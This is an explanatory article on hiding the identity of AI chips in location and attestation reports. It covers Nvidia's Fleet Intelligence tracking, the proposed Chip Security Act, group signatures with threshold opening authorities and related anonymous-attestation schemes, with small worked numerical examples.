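# Conditional de-anonymization of AI chips through threshold opening authorities

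## How AI chips report on themselves, and why their identity might be hidden

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China. Chips sold legally in other countries have still reached Chinese buyers, and American lawmakers now want chips abroad to report their location.

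A report of this kind does not have to identify the chip that sent it. Cryptographers can build a signature that proves a report came from a genuine, registered chip without showing which one. They can also give a designated authority a key that reveals the chip when someone suspects a violation, and split that key so that several authorities must act together. This arrangement is called conditional de-anonymization, and the authorities who share the key form a threshold opening authority. Chip makers already sell chips that sign reports, but those reports identify the chip. Anonymous reporting is supported by mathematical proofs, but no AI chip in use today is known to work that way.

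### Signatures, encryption and zero-knowledge proofs

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer uses the private key and a message to compute a string of numbers, the signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the message. If a single letter of the message changes, the check fails. Nobody without the private key has a practical way to produce a signature that passes.

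In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Good schemes add fresh randomness to every encryption, so that two encryptions of the same message look unrelated. Chips that encrypt their identity in every report need this randomness. If a chip's encrypted identity looked the same each time, people who could not decrypt it could still recognize the chip from one report to the next.

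A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a classic small example, a prover shows that they know a secret number $x$. A prime $p$, a base $g$ and the value $y = g^x \bmod p$ are public. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to compute $x$ from $y$ on an ordinary computer. The prover picks a random $r$ and sends $t = g^r$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $c$. The prover returns $s = r + cx$, and the verifier checks that $g^s = t \cdot y^c$.

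As a small example, let $p = 23$, $g = 2$ and the secret $x = 7$, so that $y = 13$. The prover picks $r = 5$ and sends $t = 9$. The verifier sends $c = 3$. Exponents wrap around at 11 because $2^{11}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23, so the sum $5 + 3 \cdot 7 = 26$ reduces to $s = 4$. Both sides of the check equal 16.

Someone who could answer two different challenges for the same $t$ could subtract one answer from the other and compute $x$. A cheater who does not know $x$ can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, and if the numbers are large, will almost never guess the right one. The verifier learns nothing about $x$ from the exchange, because anyone can produce a convincing transcript without the secret by choosing $s$ and $c$ first and then computing the $t$ that fits.

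When a chip files a report, nobody is there to send it a challenge, but it can compute $c$ itself as a hash (a short fingerprint) of $t$ and the report's text. This ties the proof to the text and makes the proof a signature. Group signatures rely on extending this method to longer statements, such as "I hold a valid membership credential, and the encrypted field in this report contains my identity".

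### From a key in the chip to a checked report

An attestation report is a statement about a chip's identity, state, location or activity, signed with a key held inside the chip. The H100 is Nvidia's first GPU with full support for protected computing. Each H100 carries its own key pair and a certificate, signed by Nvidia, stating that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

To check a chip, the verifier (the party that wants assurance) sends it a previously unused random number. The chip computes hashes of its firmware and selected settings, then signs them together with the random number. The random number prevents the operator, the company or body that runs the chip, from replaying an old report. The verifier then traces the chip's certificate back to Nvidia's root key, checks whether Nvidia has revoked the certificate, verifies the signature, and compares the hashes with reference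 values that Nvidia publishes for each software release.

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, automates this for whole data centres. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, an open-source program on each server collects the signed evidence and forwards it to Nvidia's verification service, which returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand, and cover only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor older Hopper chips, including H100s, but does not attest them. The manufacturer need not be the only verifier. Intel documents a set-up in which its own service and Nvidia's act as independent verifiers.

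These reports identify the chip that produced them. The result format in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* has a field for a "Universal Entity Id" in each of its three versions, and version 1.0 also included the GPU's unique serial identifier. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the format, each device in a request gets its own signed token. Deleting the identifying fields would not make the chip anonymous, because a verifier needs the chip's own public key to check an ordinary signature. That key belongs to only one chip, so it serves as a serial number and links every report verified with it to that chip. Hiding the chip's identity requires a different kind of signature, called a group signature, which proves that the signer belongs to a group without showing which member signed.

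Location is less well covered, since none of the fields in that list records it. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide explains that the Fleet Intelligence dashboard gets a machine's "compute zone" from the agent on the operator's own server, or shows it as unassigned if the agent sends nothing. A dishonest operator could presumably enter the wrong zone. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026) mentions Nvidia software that estimates position from network delays, which is harder to fake. This whole subject presupposes a signed, trustworthy statement of location, which goes beyond what Nvidia has documented so far.

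### The push to track chips

Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves, and in the same announcement denied that its GPUs had any backdoors. But Tom's Hardware reported that during 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. Elsewhere enrolment stayed voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

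On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where, for audits by the Commerce Department. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026). Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how auditors would confirm a location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) pointed out.

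The Chip Security Act would make such tracking a legal requirement. The 2025 Senate text would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered chips, using any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July of that year, would accept methods as varied as periodic on-site inspections, periodic certifications by companies with American headquarters that they still control all their chips, and "ping-based" checks. In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds cannot have come through fibre from more than about 500 kilometres away. Only this last method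 needs anything from the chip itself, which must sign its reply because otherwise another machine near the server could answer in its place.

Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 as new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told the same magazine that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia did not confirm this. The think tank CSET found in September that the signal method was also the cheapest option.

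The bill has come close to passing. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page, and by November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reports that Tim Scott, the last committee chairman who had not yet consented, agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, and congressional leaders had not yet released the text. Eastland reports that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, and that chipmakers would also have to notify the government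 of suspected diversion.

According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, the House version would let the Commerce Department keep an inventory of each covered chip with its current location and end user. That inventory would be a chip registry, a record that ties each chip's identity to its owner and place of installation, and one government would hold it.

### What an identified stream gives away

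Although a single identified report is fairly harmless, a year of them gives a detailed account of a company. Anyone holding the reports can count distinct identifiers to learn how large a fleet is, how fast it grows and when it stops growing. If 8,000 identifiers stop reporting in one country and appear in another three weeks later, the holder can see a relocation that the company may not have announced. The Fleet Intelligence dashboard also graphs each machine's utilisation, temperature and power draw. Thousands of chips running at full load for ten weeks and then slowing down at the same time would look very much like a large training run, and the date it ended would be valuable to a competitor.

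Replacing serial numbers with fixed code names would not help much, because all of these inferences need only linking, which means establishing that two reports come from the same chip. A single slip that ties a code name to a company then exposes every report made under that name.

Operators have good reason to keep such information from their supplier, which also sells to their rivals, and from any government that might leak it. The countries where the data centres stand also have reasons to keep it secret. A foreign agency that holds this stream knows how much computing capacity a country has and roughly where it is, which is useful in trade talks and more useful in a war. Host states may not all want secrecy, though. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia to disclose *more*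 about the companies that buy its GPUs, to prevent illegal re-export. A government could still want to see who buys chips on its own soil but object to Washington seeing the same thing hour by hour.

### The case for simply naming every chip

Complete anonymity would prevent exposure, but it would ruin enforcement. Each report would prove that a genuine chip sent it, and nobody could ever find out which one. If a report came from a forbidden country, investigators would know that some chip had got there, but they would have no owner to question and no sale to investigate.

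There are reasons to name every chip, as Fleet Intelligence does. The method runs on hardware already in data centres and needs no new cryptography. It also needs no committee of key holders, which could stall an urgent case or abuse its power. The manufacturer and the licensing authority often know the first buyer anyway.

Identified reports also show which chips are missing, which anonymous schemes struggle to do. A smuggler would presumably start by stopping the chip from reporting. If reports are identified, the verifier can find the absent chip by comparing the registry with the senders. With anonymous reports, the verifier sees only a total that is one short, and if one chip in a hundred is down for repairs at any time, a fleet of 100,000 is already about 1,000 reports short every hour. Opening, which means revealing which chip signed a given report, doesn't help because the missing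 chip hasn't sent one. The total can also be faked unless the scheme exposes a chip that signs twice in the same hour, because one chip in a permitted data centre could file the reports of ten that have left it.

These objections are serious, and they limit where hiding a chip's identity makes sense. It makes the most sense where chips have to report. Infobae reports that Foster plans a bill for next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and make each chip verify its licence before it connects. Under a rule like that, a diverted chip would have to report or stop being useful, so anonymous reports would weaken enforcement much less.

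Supporters of naming also reply that the identified reports could be kept in a locked database, with strict rules on who may look and when. That may be good enough for many purposes, but it protects identities only while the rules are followed. Whoever runs the database can read all of it at any time, and so can a thief or a later government with different aims. If the identities are encrypted inside the reports and the key is split among several bodies, the same failure exposes nothing until enough of those bodies cooperate. Whether that protection justifies the added complexity depends on how far operators and host states trust the database's owner, and on whether they would accept reporting without that protection.

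### The middle option, with an example

Conditional de-anonymization keeps reports anonymous by default but lets a designated opening authority identify the chip behind a particular report for cause. The literature on hardware governance, the study of controls built into or around AI chips, discusses attestation and location checks at length. It appears to contain no proposal for AI chips that specifies an opening authority, with named key holders and a rule for when they may act. The cryptographic methods were developed for other uses, and applying them to AI chips is so far only an idea.

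In a hypothetical example, 100,000 registered chips, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers, are in data centres across several countries. Each sends one report an hour, for a total of 2.4 million reports a day and 876 million a year.

Before a chip enters service, the issuer admits it to the group and gives it a membership credential, and the registry records its owner and intended location. Once in service, the chip produces a group signature every hour. Each signature contains the chip's identity, encrypted under a public key. The matching private key is split among seven openers, and any five of them can together decrypt the identity.

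The verifier can confirm that each report it receives is fresh and comes from a registered chip, and it can read the chip's location. It should learn nothing else, but the signature alone cannot guarantee this. If reports come straight from an operator's servers, the network address reveals the operator, as does a location exact to the building. A workable design would have to send reports through a relay and give locations coarsely, perhaps by country.

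A report with a valid signature shows a forbidden location. The verifier cannot tell whose chip sent it, so it takes the report and its reasons for suspicion to the openers. At least five openers must agree before their combined shares can reveal the chip. They also produce a proof that they have named the right one. In cryptography, whoever checks this proof is called the judge, which might be a court, the accused operator or a member of the public with a computer. The check guards against framing, which means making a report appear to come from a chip that did not sign it.

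The registry then supplies the owner's name, and an ordinary investigation can begin. It may find that the chip was smuggled, or that a technician recorded the wrong country. The reports of the other 99,999 chips stay anonymous, and so do the suspect chip's earlier reports. To find those earlier reports, the authorities would need a separate and broader power called tracing, which identifies all the reports a given chip has signed.

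## How a group signature hides a chip and lets an authority name it

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991, and their definition already included opening. *Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) described a scheme compact enough for two uses that resemble AI chip reporting: computers that prove to a remote party what software they run, and cars that broadcast their speed and location. The walk-through uses this scheme because it is simple, and applies it to hypothetical chips.

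### Setup and joining

The scheme computes with points on an elliptic curve. These behave much like the large numbers in the earlier zero-knowledge proof example, and their exponents are just as hard to recover. The points belong to two groups, with public bases $g_1$ and $g_2$. A function $e$, called a pairing, takes one point from each group and satisfies $e(P^m, Q^n) = e(P, Q)^{mn}$. The pairing lets people check how two hidden exponents multiply without knowing either.

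At setup, the issuer picks a secret number $\gamma$ and publishes $w = g_2^{\gamma}$. The opener picks two secret numbers, $k_1$ and $k_2$, and publishes three elements $u$, $v$ and $h$ for which $u^{k_1} = v^{k_2} = h$. The chips have no keys yet. In the original paper, a single procedure generates all the keys, but $\gamma$ does not depend on $k_1$ or $k_2$, so separate organisations can generate the issuer's and opener's keys. The pair $(k_1, k_2)$ is the opening key, which several authorities could share.

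When a chip joins, the issuer picks a random number $x$ and computes $A = g_1^{1/(\gamma+x)}$. The pair $(A, x)$ is the chip's membership credential, and $A$ doubles as its identity. Only someone who knows $\gamma$ can compute $A$ this way, but anyone who sees a pair can check it, because the exponents cancel:

$$e(A,\; w\,g_2^{x}) = e\left(g_1^{1/(\gamma+x)},\; g_2^{\gamma+x}\right) = e(g_1, g_2)$$

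The chip now holds $(A, x)$. The issuer holds $\gamma$ and, in the basic version, knows every credential it has issued. The opener holds $(k_1, k_2)$ and needs a list matching each $A$ to a chip, which the chip registry could supply. The scheme relies on the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption. If that assumption is true, chips cannot compute a valid new pair even by pooling their credentials.

### Signing a report

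For every report, the chip picks two new random numbers $a$ and $b$ and encrypts its identity:

$$T_1 = u^a, \qquad T_2 = v^b, \qquad T_3 = A \cdot h^{a+b}$$

The factor $h^{a+b}$ masks $A$. The opener removes the mask using the other two elements, which are useless to anyone without $k_1$ and $k_2$.

This small example of the encryption uses numbers modulo 23 and exponents modulo 11. Let $k_1 = 3$, $k_2 = 4$, $u = 16$, $v = 8$ and $h = 2$. A chip with identity $A = 18$ picks $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ and sends $(3, 16, 4)$. Later it picks $a = 6$ and $b = 3$ and sends $(4, 6, 16)$. To open the first triple, the opener computes the mask $3^3 \cdot 16^4 = 13$ and divides 4 by 13. This gives 18, because $13 \cdot 18$ leaves remainder 4 when divided by 23. For the second triple, the mask is $4^3 \cdot 6^4 = 6$, and dividing 16 by 6 also gives 18.

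Encryption alone proves nothing, since any computer could encrypt a made-up identity. The chip must also show that the identity inside belongs to a valid credential that it holds. It does so by replacing $A$ in the credential check with $T_3 \cdot h^{-(a+b)}$, which is the same element:

$$e\left(T_3\, h^{-(a+b)},\; w\,g_2^{x}\right) = e(g_1, g_2)$$

The chip must prove it knows $a$, $b$ and $x$ that make this true. Multiplying out the exponents produces the products $xa$ and $xb$, but the basic proof method handles only single secrets in an exponent. The chip therefore treats the products as two more secrets, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and proves that $T_1^x = u^{d_1}$ and $T_2^x = v^{d_2}$, which hold only if it multiplied correctly. With the original equation, $T_1 = u^a$ and $T_2 = v^b$, the chip has five equations in five secrets to prove.

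The rest of the proof works like the earlier one for $g^x$, but with five secrets. The chip picks five random numbers and uses them to compute five commitments, $R_1$ to $R_5$. It hashes these together with the report's text and the three encrypted elements to get the challenge $c$. Then it computes an answer $s = r + c \cdot \text{secret}$ for each secret. The signature consists of $T_1$, $T_2$, $T_3$, $c$ and the five answers.

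### Checking, opening and expelling

The verifier needs only public values. It recomputes the commitments from the answers (for example, $R_1 = u^{s_a}/T_1^c$), hashes them with the report and accepts if the hash equals $c$.

A signature contains three group elements and six ordinary numbers. In 2004 it took 192 bytes and was about as secure as a 1024-bit RSA key, which is too weak by today's standards. On BLS12-381, a curve now in common use, each element takes 48 bytes and each number 32, so a signature takes 336 bytes. The original security proof uses a map between the two groups that this curve lacks, so a designer would need an adapted proof. In the example of 100,000 chips that report every hour, the signatures would add about 0.8 gigabytes a day. The verifier would check about 28 reports a second, each requiring one pairing and six exponentiations, which is a modest load for a server.

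To open a report, the opener first checks the signature and then computes

$$A = \frac{T_3}{T_1^{k_1} \cdot T_2^{k_2}}$$

This works because $T_1^{k_1} = u^{a k_1} = h^a$ and $T_2^{k_2} = h^b$, so the denominator equals the mask. The opener then looks up $A$ in its list to find the chip's name. A large quantum computer could calculate $k_1$ and $k_2$ from the public values and do the same.

Once the opener has named a chip, the issuer can expel it. The issuer publishes the chip's number, $x'$, and an element derived from its credential. Anyone can compute a new group public key from these, and every other chip uses them to update its own credential. The update formula for a chip with number $x$ divides by $x - x'$, which is zero for the expelled chip, so that chip cannot update its credential. A chip that has been switched off must apply every update it missed before verifiers will accept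 its reports.

### Why an opening needs a proof

In the 2004 scheme, opening a signature produces a name but no proof that the name is correct. An accused operator cannot check the decryption without the opening key. A dishonest opener could therefore name a political enemy's chip, or name someone else's chip to protect a friend.

The 2005 model by Bellare, Shi and Zhang is still the usual starting point for groups that admit new members over time. It requires the opener to prove that the member it names made the signature, and it adds a judge who checks that proof. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi, 2025) lists the inputs to this check: the message, the signature, the issuer's public key, the accused member's public key and the opener's proof. Anyone can be the judge because none of these inputs is secret.

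In the 2004 scheme, the opener can produce such a proof with the method from the signing step. It publishes $A$ and proves that it knows $k_1$ and $k_2$ for which $u^{k_1} = h$, $v^{k_2} = h$ and $T_1^{k_1} \cdot T_2^{k_2} = T_3/A$. This convinces the judge that the report contains $A$. The opener does not have to release the key, and releasing it would expose every other report.

The judge also has to know whose identity $A$ is. If that depends on a list the issuer can edit, the issuer could swap two entries, and a correct decryption would then lead to an innocent owner. To prevent this, each chip can sign its new identity with a separate, ordinary key when it joins, and the registry can keep the signature as evidence. The judge can then check that signature with the accused member's public key. The key pair that Nvidia already builds into each H100 could be used for this.

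According to *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures* (2012), the 2005 model also gives no guarantee about openings that involve a corrupt member, who might forge a proof that he signed something another member had signed. A smuggler could use such a proof as an alibi, claiming that a report from a licensed data centre came from a chip that had already left the country. Jens Groth's 2007 scheme had this weakness, and a fairly simple change repaired it. Quispe and colleagues include the missing guarantee, called opening soundness, in their list of requirements. It means that nobody can produce a signature that opens to two different members.

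### Anonymity, traceability and non-frameability

Bellare, Shi and Zhang defined security through three games against an attacker. In the anonymity game, the attacker chooses two chips and a message. A hidden coin toss $\beta$ decides which of the two signs, and the attacker sees the signature and outputs a guess $\beta'$. The scheme is anonymous if no practical attacker has more than a negligible advantage, where

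$$\text{advantage} = \left|\Pr[\beta' = 1 \mid \beta = 1] - \Pr[\beta' = 1 \mid \beta = 0]\right|$$

The definitions are strict about what the attacker may already have in hand.

| Property | What the attacker has | What the attacker must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The issuer's key, every chip's signing key, and openings of any reports except the one in question | Tell which of two chips signed a report |
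| Traceability | The opening key and the keys of any corrupt chips, but not the issuer's key | Produce a valid report that an honest opener cannot attribute to a member, with a proof the judge accepts |
| Non-frameability | The issuer's key, the opening key and the keys of all chips except the victim | Produce a report and a proof that convince the judge that the victim signed something it did not sign |

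The 2004 scheme does not meet this standard for anonymity because its proof assumes the attacker cannot request openings. Boneh and colleagues considered that reasonable, since they expected access to openings to be tightly controlled. With AI chips, however, verifiers would regularly request openings, and some verifiers may be dishonest.

The encryption alone does not prevent tampering, because anyone can multiply $T_1$ by $u^{a'}$, $T_2$ by $v^{b'}$ and $T_3$ by $h^{a'+b'}$ to get a new-looking encryption of the same identity. If openers decrypted triples without checking the signature, a dishonest verifier could take the triple from a competitor's report, disguise it this way and submit it as evidence in an unrelated case. Checking the whole signature first stops this attack, because the altered triple needs a new proof that only the chip can make. There might still be subtler attacks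 that the 2004 proof does not rule out.

The scheme also falls short on framing. The issuer creates every credential in the basic version, so it can sign as any chip.

### When the issuer or the opener is dishonest

The guarantees of the 2005 model depend on assumptions about who is honest and on registration records that the issuer and opener share. *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig, 2025, revised October 2026) removes the shared records and examines a malicious issuer and a malicious opener separately.

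If the issuer is malicious and the opener is honest, every valid signature still opens to some identity, but that identity may not have joined the group properly. A corrupt licensing agency could therefore forge reports from chips that do not exist. Opening one of these reports would give investigators an identity and a proof, but there would be no owner to find.

Krenn and colleagues constructed a scheme that satisfies 2005-style definitions, yet lets a malicious opener sign valid reports that belong to no member, even when the issuer is honest. They built it to show that the definitions are too weak, so practical schemes do not necessarily have the same flaw. If one did, the openers could sign reports in place of chips that had left a data centre, and the total number of reports would still look right.

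Krenn and colleagues propose three further requirements:

- *Certificate-unforgeability:* every valid signature depends on a membership certificate that the issuer actually issued.
- *Key-unforgeability:* nobody can sign without the member's signing key that belongs to the certificate.
- *Opening-unforgeability:* the judge never accepts an opening that names an identity to which the issuer gave no membership.

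None of these follows from the others, so a designer has to prove each one. In the paper's first version, Krenn and colleagues counted eight security properties and showed that seven of them do not guarantee the eighth. They also give a construction that meets the old and new requirements under mild assumptions, so the stronger standard can be met, at least in theory.

For AI chips, if the issuer and the openers could all rely on one registry that nobody could secretly alter, an opener could spot an identity with no entry, which would solve part of the problem. But if the issuer's own government ran the registry, foreign operators would have good reason to insist on the three extra properties.

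### A manufacturer that installs the keys

Boneh and colleagues describe an extension that stops the issuer from signing as a member. The chip picks another secret, $y$, and the issuer helps it obtain a credential $(A, x, y)$ that satisfies $A^{\gamma+x} \cdot h_1^{\,y} = g_1$, where $h_1$ is another public element. Each signature must include a proof that the signer knows $y$, which the issuer cannot produce because it never learns $y$.

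But the manufacturer makes the hardware that picks $y$. If factory equipment writes $y$ into the chip, or if the manufacturer can predict the output of the chip's random number generator, the manufacturer also knows $y$. It could then sign a report that places a customer's chip in a forbidden country, and the later safeguards would not catch the forgery even if they all worked as designed. Five of the seven openers would agree that the report looked suspicious, their decryption would be correct, the judge would accept the proof, and the registry entry would lead to an innocent owner. Non-frameability doesn't prevent this, because it covers only chips whose keys are secret.

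A chip can also be framed if the judge relies on device keys that the manufacturer certifies. The manufacturer could certify a key of its own under that chip's name and use it to enrol a double of the chip.

Nvidia would have little commercial reason to frame its own customers, but a government might compel it to, and a thief who copied the factory's records could frame them too. This possibility also makes honest openings weaker evidence, since a guilty operator could claim that someone had used the factory's copy of the key.

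A manufacturer could defeat anonymity as well. Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, in *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, consider hardware that hides identifying information in numbers that should be random. This would be easy with the 2004 scheme, because anyone who can predict $a$ and $b$ can compute $A = T_3/h^{a+b}$ without the opening key. In the example with seven openers, the manufacturer could identify a chip without the consent of any of them.

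The proposed remedy is a "sanitizer", a component that sits between the chip and the outside world. It adds its own randomness when the chip's secret is created and re-randomises every signature before passing it on. It also checks that the chip has not switched to a different, pre-arranged secret since joining. The sanitizer holds no signing key and can run on a company's network gateway, so an operator could buy it from a different supplier than the chip's. Several sanitizers can run in series, and only one needs good randomness unknown to the attacker to block the hidden channel.

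To provide this protection, Faonio and colleagues had to use a different kind of proof from the 2004 scheme's, because nobody can re-randomise proofs that use a hash as the challenge. Their signatures have at least 28 group elements. Their design also has no opener, and someone would have to add one and prove the combination secure.

A simpler precaution would be to have each chip generate $y$ itself after delivery, mixing in randomness from the operator, and to give the issuer's job to a body other than the manufacturer. This would protect against the theft of factory records, but not against a chip that the manufacturer had deliberately designed to leak its key.

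### Anonymous attestation without an opener

Computer makers have already shipped anonymous attestation on a large scale, but without an opener. Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) is a standard for the Trusted Platform Module, a small security processor on a PC's motherboard. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues put the number of these modules at about 200 million when they wrote *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*. A module joins a group with the help of an issuer and then signs statements about its machine's configuration. Nobody, not even the issuer, can open the signatures.

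DAA allows a limited form of linking. The signer and the verifier can agree on a label called a basename. The signature then includes a tag computed from the basename $B$ and the module's secret $y$, typically $H(B)^y$, where $H$ is a hash function. A module always produces the same tag for a given basename, but its tags for different basenames look unrelated.

Such tags would let a verifier detect a chip that files reports on behalf of missing ones. If the basename were the date and hour, all the chip's reports from one hour would carry the same tag. The verifier would notice the repeated tag at once but would not learn which chip was cheating, and could not link the chip's tags from one hour to the next. The 2004 scheme has no such tag, but a designer could presumably add one to a scheme that also has an opener.

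The tags also let verifiers reject stolen keys. If someone extracts a module's secret key and publishes it, verifiers can add it to a "rogue list", compute the tag that each listed key would produce, and refuse any signature with a matching tag. But verifiers can't list a key that hasn't leaked, and a smuggled AI chip's key would normally still be inside the chip. Bernhard and colleagues are unsure how even owners who want to revoke their own module would get the key out.

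The same calculation weakens privacy, because anyone who learns $y$ can compute the chip's tag for any past basename and pick out its old reports. The 2004 scheme does not have this weakness, because its anonymity proof holds even against an attacker who has every chip's signing key. A manufacturer that kept copies of the keys could frame chips under either scheme, but with tags it could also pick out each chip's reports.

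DAA shows that a security proof can miss a property the scheme is meant to provide. Bernhard and colleagues found that the original security model for the deployed version failed to capture linking. The proof would have held even with a linking procedure that matched every pair of signatures, or one that matched none. They also found an attack on linking in the deployed scheme. It was easy to fix, and they concede that whether it counts as an attack depends on what one thinks DAA promises. The standard had left that vague for years, even though many researchers had studied it.

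Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) goes further in revoking bad devices. Intel used it for SGX, a processor feature that runs programs in a protected area. EPID has a rogue list for leaked keys, and Faonio and colleagues explain that it can also revoke a device using only one of its signatures. The signature goes on a public list, and each device must then prove in zero knowledge that its key did not produce any signature on the list. The revoked device cannot do this, so verifiers reject it without learning which device it is.

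If AI chips had to report in order to operate, this would be a real penalty, because a report sent from a forbidden country would go on the list and the chip would stop being useful. No authority would hold a key that could expose everyone, so there would be no openers to corrupt. Anyone who wants to add an opener should have to explain why the list is not enough.

A smuggled chip is usually part of a larger operation. Revoking by signature disables one chip but does not identify its buyer, the company that resold it or the other 499 chips in the shipment. It also makes errors harder to correct. If a technician entered the wrong country, an innocent operator's chip would stop working, and nobody would know whom to notify.

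The lists also make signatures longer. An EPID signature contains $8 + 5n$ group elements, where $n$ is the number of signatures on the list. With 1,000 entries, each report would need 5,008 elements, compared with three elements and six numbers in the 2004 scheme. Faonio and colleagues reduce this to $28 + 2n$, which is smaller when the list has seven or more entries but still grows with every revocation.

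### Anonymous reports from GPUs in Penrose

Researchers have designed at least one system for collecting anonymous reports from GPUs, but it does not use group signatures. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) is meant to let chip designers see how their products perform on real workloads without learning who runs what. The team, two of whose four members are affiliated with Nvidia, tested the system on 32 GPUs and simulated a deployment of 100,000.

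Penrose gets its anonymity from the network and from encryption. Each participating machine encrypts its measurements and sends them through Tor, a chain of relays that hides the sender's address. A server adds up the encrypted figures without being able to read them, and the chip designer decrypts only the totals. This doesn't prove that a report came from a real GPU, so a dishonest participant could send invented figures. McDougall and colleagues mention several possible remedies. One is the H100's built-in signing key, which would identify the chip. They also mention DAA and EPID, but their system includes neither.

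A group signature does not hide the sender's network address, so it needs a relay, which Penrose has. In a test of its Tor connection, 70 per cent of requests finished in under two seconds and 90 per cent in under eight. That is fast enough for hourly reports but far too slow for a ping-based location check, because a two-second reply could have come from anywhere on Earth. The trusted server would have to time the chip over a direct connection, which would reveal the network address that the relay is meant to hide.

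## Sharing the opening key among several authorities

In the 2004 scheme, a single opener holds $k_1$ and $k_2$ and can identify the chip behind any report. In the example of 100,000 chips, one bribed employee or stolen backup could reveal which chips sent 876 million reports a year. The usual remedy is a t-of-n threshold, which requires any $t$ of the $n$ key holders to act together. Election systems already protect ballots this way, and cryptographers have published threshold schemes for group signatures.

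### Splitting a key into shares

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to split a number into $n$ shares so that any $t$ of them are enough to recover it, while $t-1$ reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of two, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can work out the line and find the secret, but one person can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height.

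Suppose the opening key is 7, and exponents wrap around at 11 as in the earlier examples. A dealer picks a random slope, 3, and uses the line

$$f(z) = 7 + 3z \bmod 11$$

Opener 1 receives $f(1) = 10$, opener 2 receives $f(2) = 2$ and opener 3 receives $f(3) = 5$. To recover $f(0)$, the participating openers multiply their shares by weights and add the results. The weight for opener $i$ is the product of $j/(j-i)$ over the other participants $j$. If openers 1 and 3 take part, the weights are $3/2$ and $-1/2$. Dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6 here, because $2 \cdot 6$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11, so the weights become 7 and 5. The sum $7 \cdot 10 + 5 \cdot 5 = 95$ leaves remainder 7, which is the key.

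Opener 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at $z = 1$. If the key were 0, the slope would be 10, and if the key were 4, the slope would be 6. Every possible key fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes are equally likely, so a single share reveals nothing about the key, however much computing power its holder has.

Higher thresholds use a curve with more coefficients. A 5-of-7 arrangement uses $f(z) = k + a_1 z + a_2 z^2 + a_3 z^3 + a_4 z^4$, which takes five points to determine. The key can still be recovered if two shares are lost, and it stays secret if four are stolen.

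### Generating the key without a dealer

The dealer knows the whole key, so splitting it among several authorities protects nothing if the dealer keeps a copy. In some systems that look like threshold schemes, the whole key stays in one place permanently. *REACTIVE* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira) describes an early version of Estonia's internet voting system that needed several officials to insert their "cryptosticks" before it would decrypt ballots, although one hardware module held the complete key. Anyone who extracted the key from that module could have decrypted the ballots without the officials.

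Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each opener acts as dealer for a random secret of its own, and the opening key is the sum of these secrets, which nobody ever computes. In the toy case, the three openers could choose these lines:

| | Line | Sent to opener 1 | Sent to opener 2 | Sent to opener 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opener 1 | $2 + 5z$ | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Opener 2 | $4 + z$ | 5 | 6 | 7 |
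| Opener 3 | $1 + 8z$ | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum mod 11 | $7 + 3z$ | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Each opener adds up its own column and gets the same share as before. It also publishes $2$ raised to each of its coefficients, modulo 23, so opener 1 publishes $2^2 = 4$ and $2^5 = 9$. Opener 2, which privately received the number 1 from opener 1, can check that $2^1$ equals $4 \cdot 9^2$ modulo 23. A wrong share would fail this check. Multiplying the three published constants, $4 \cdot 16 \cdot 2$, gives the public key, 13, which is $2^7$ modulo 23.

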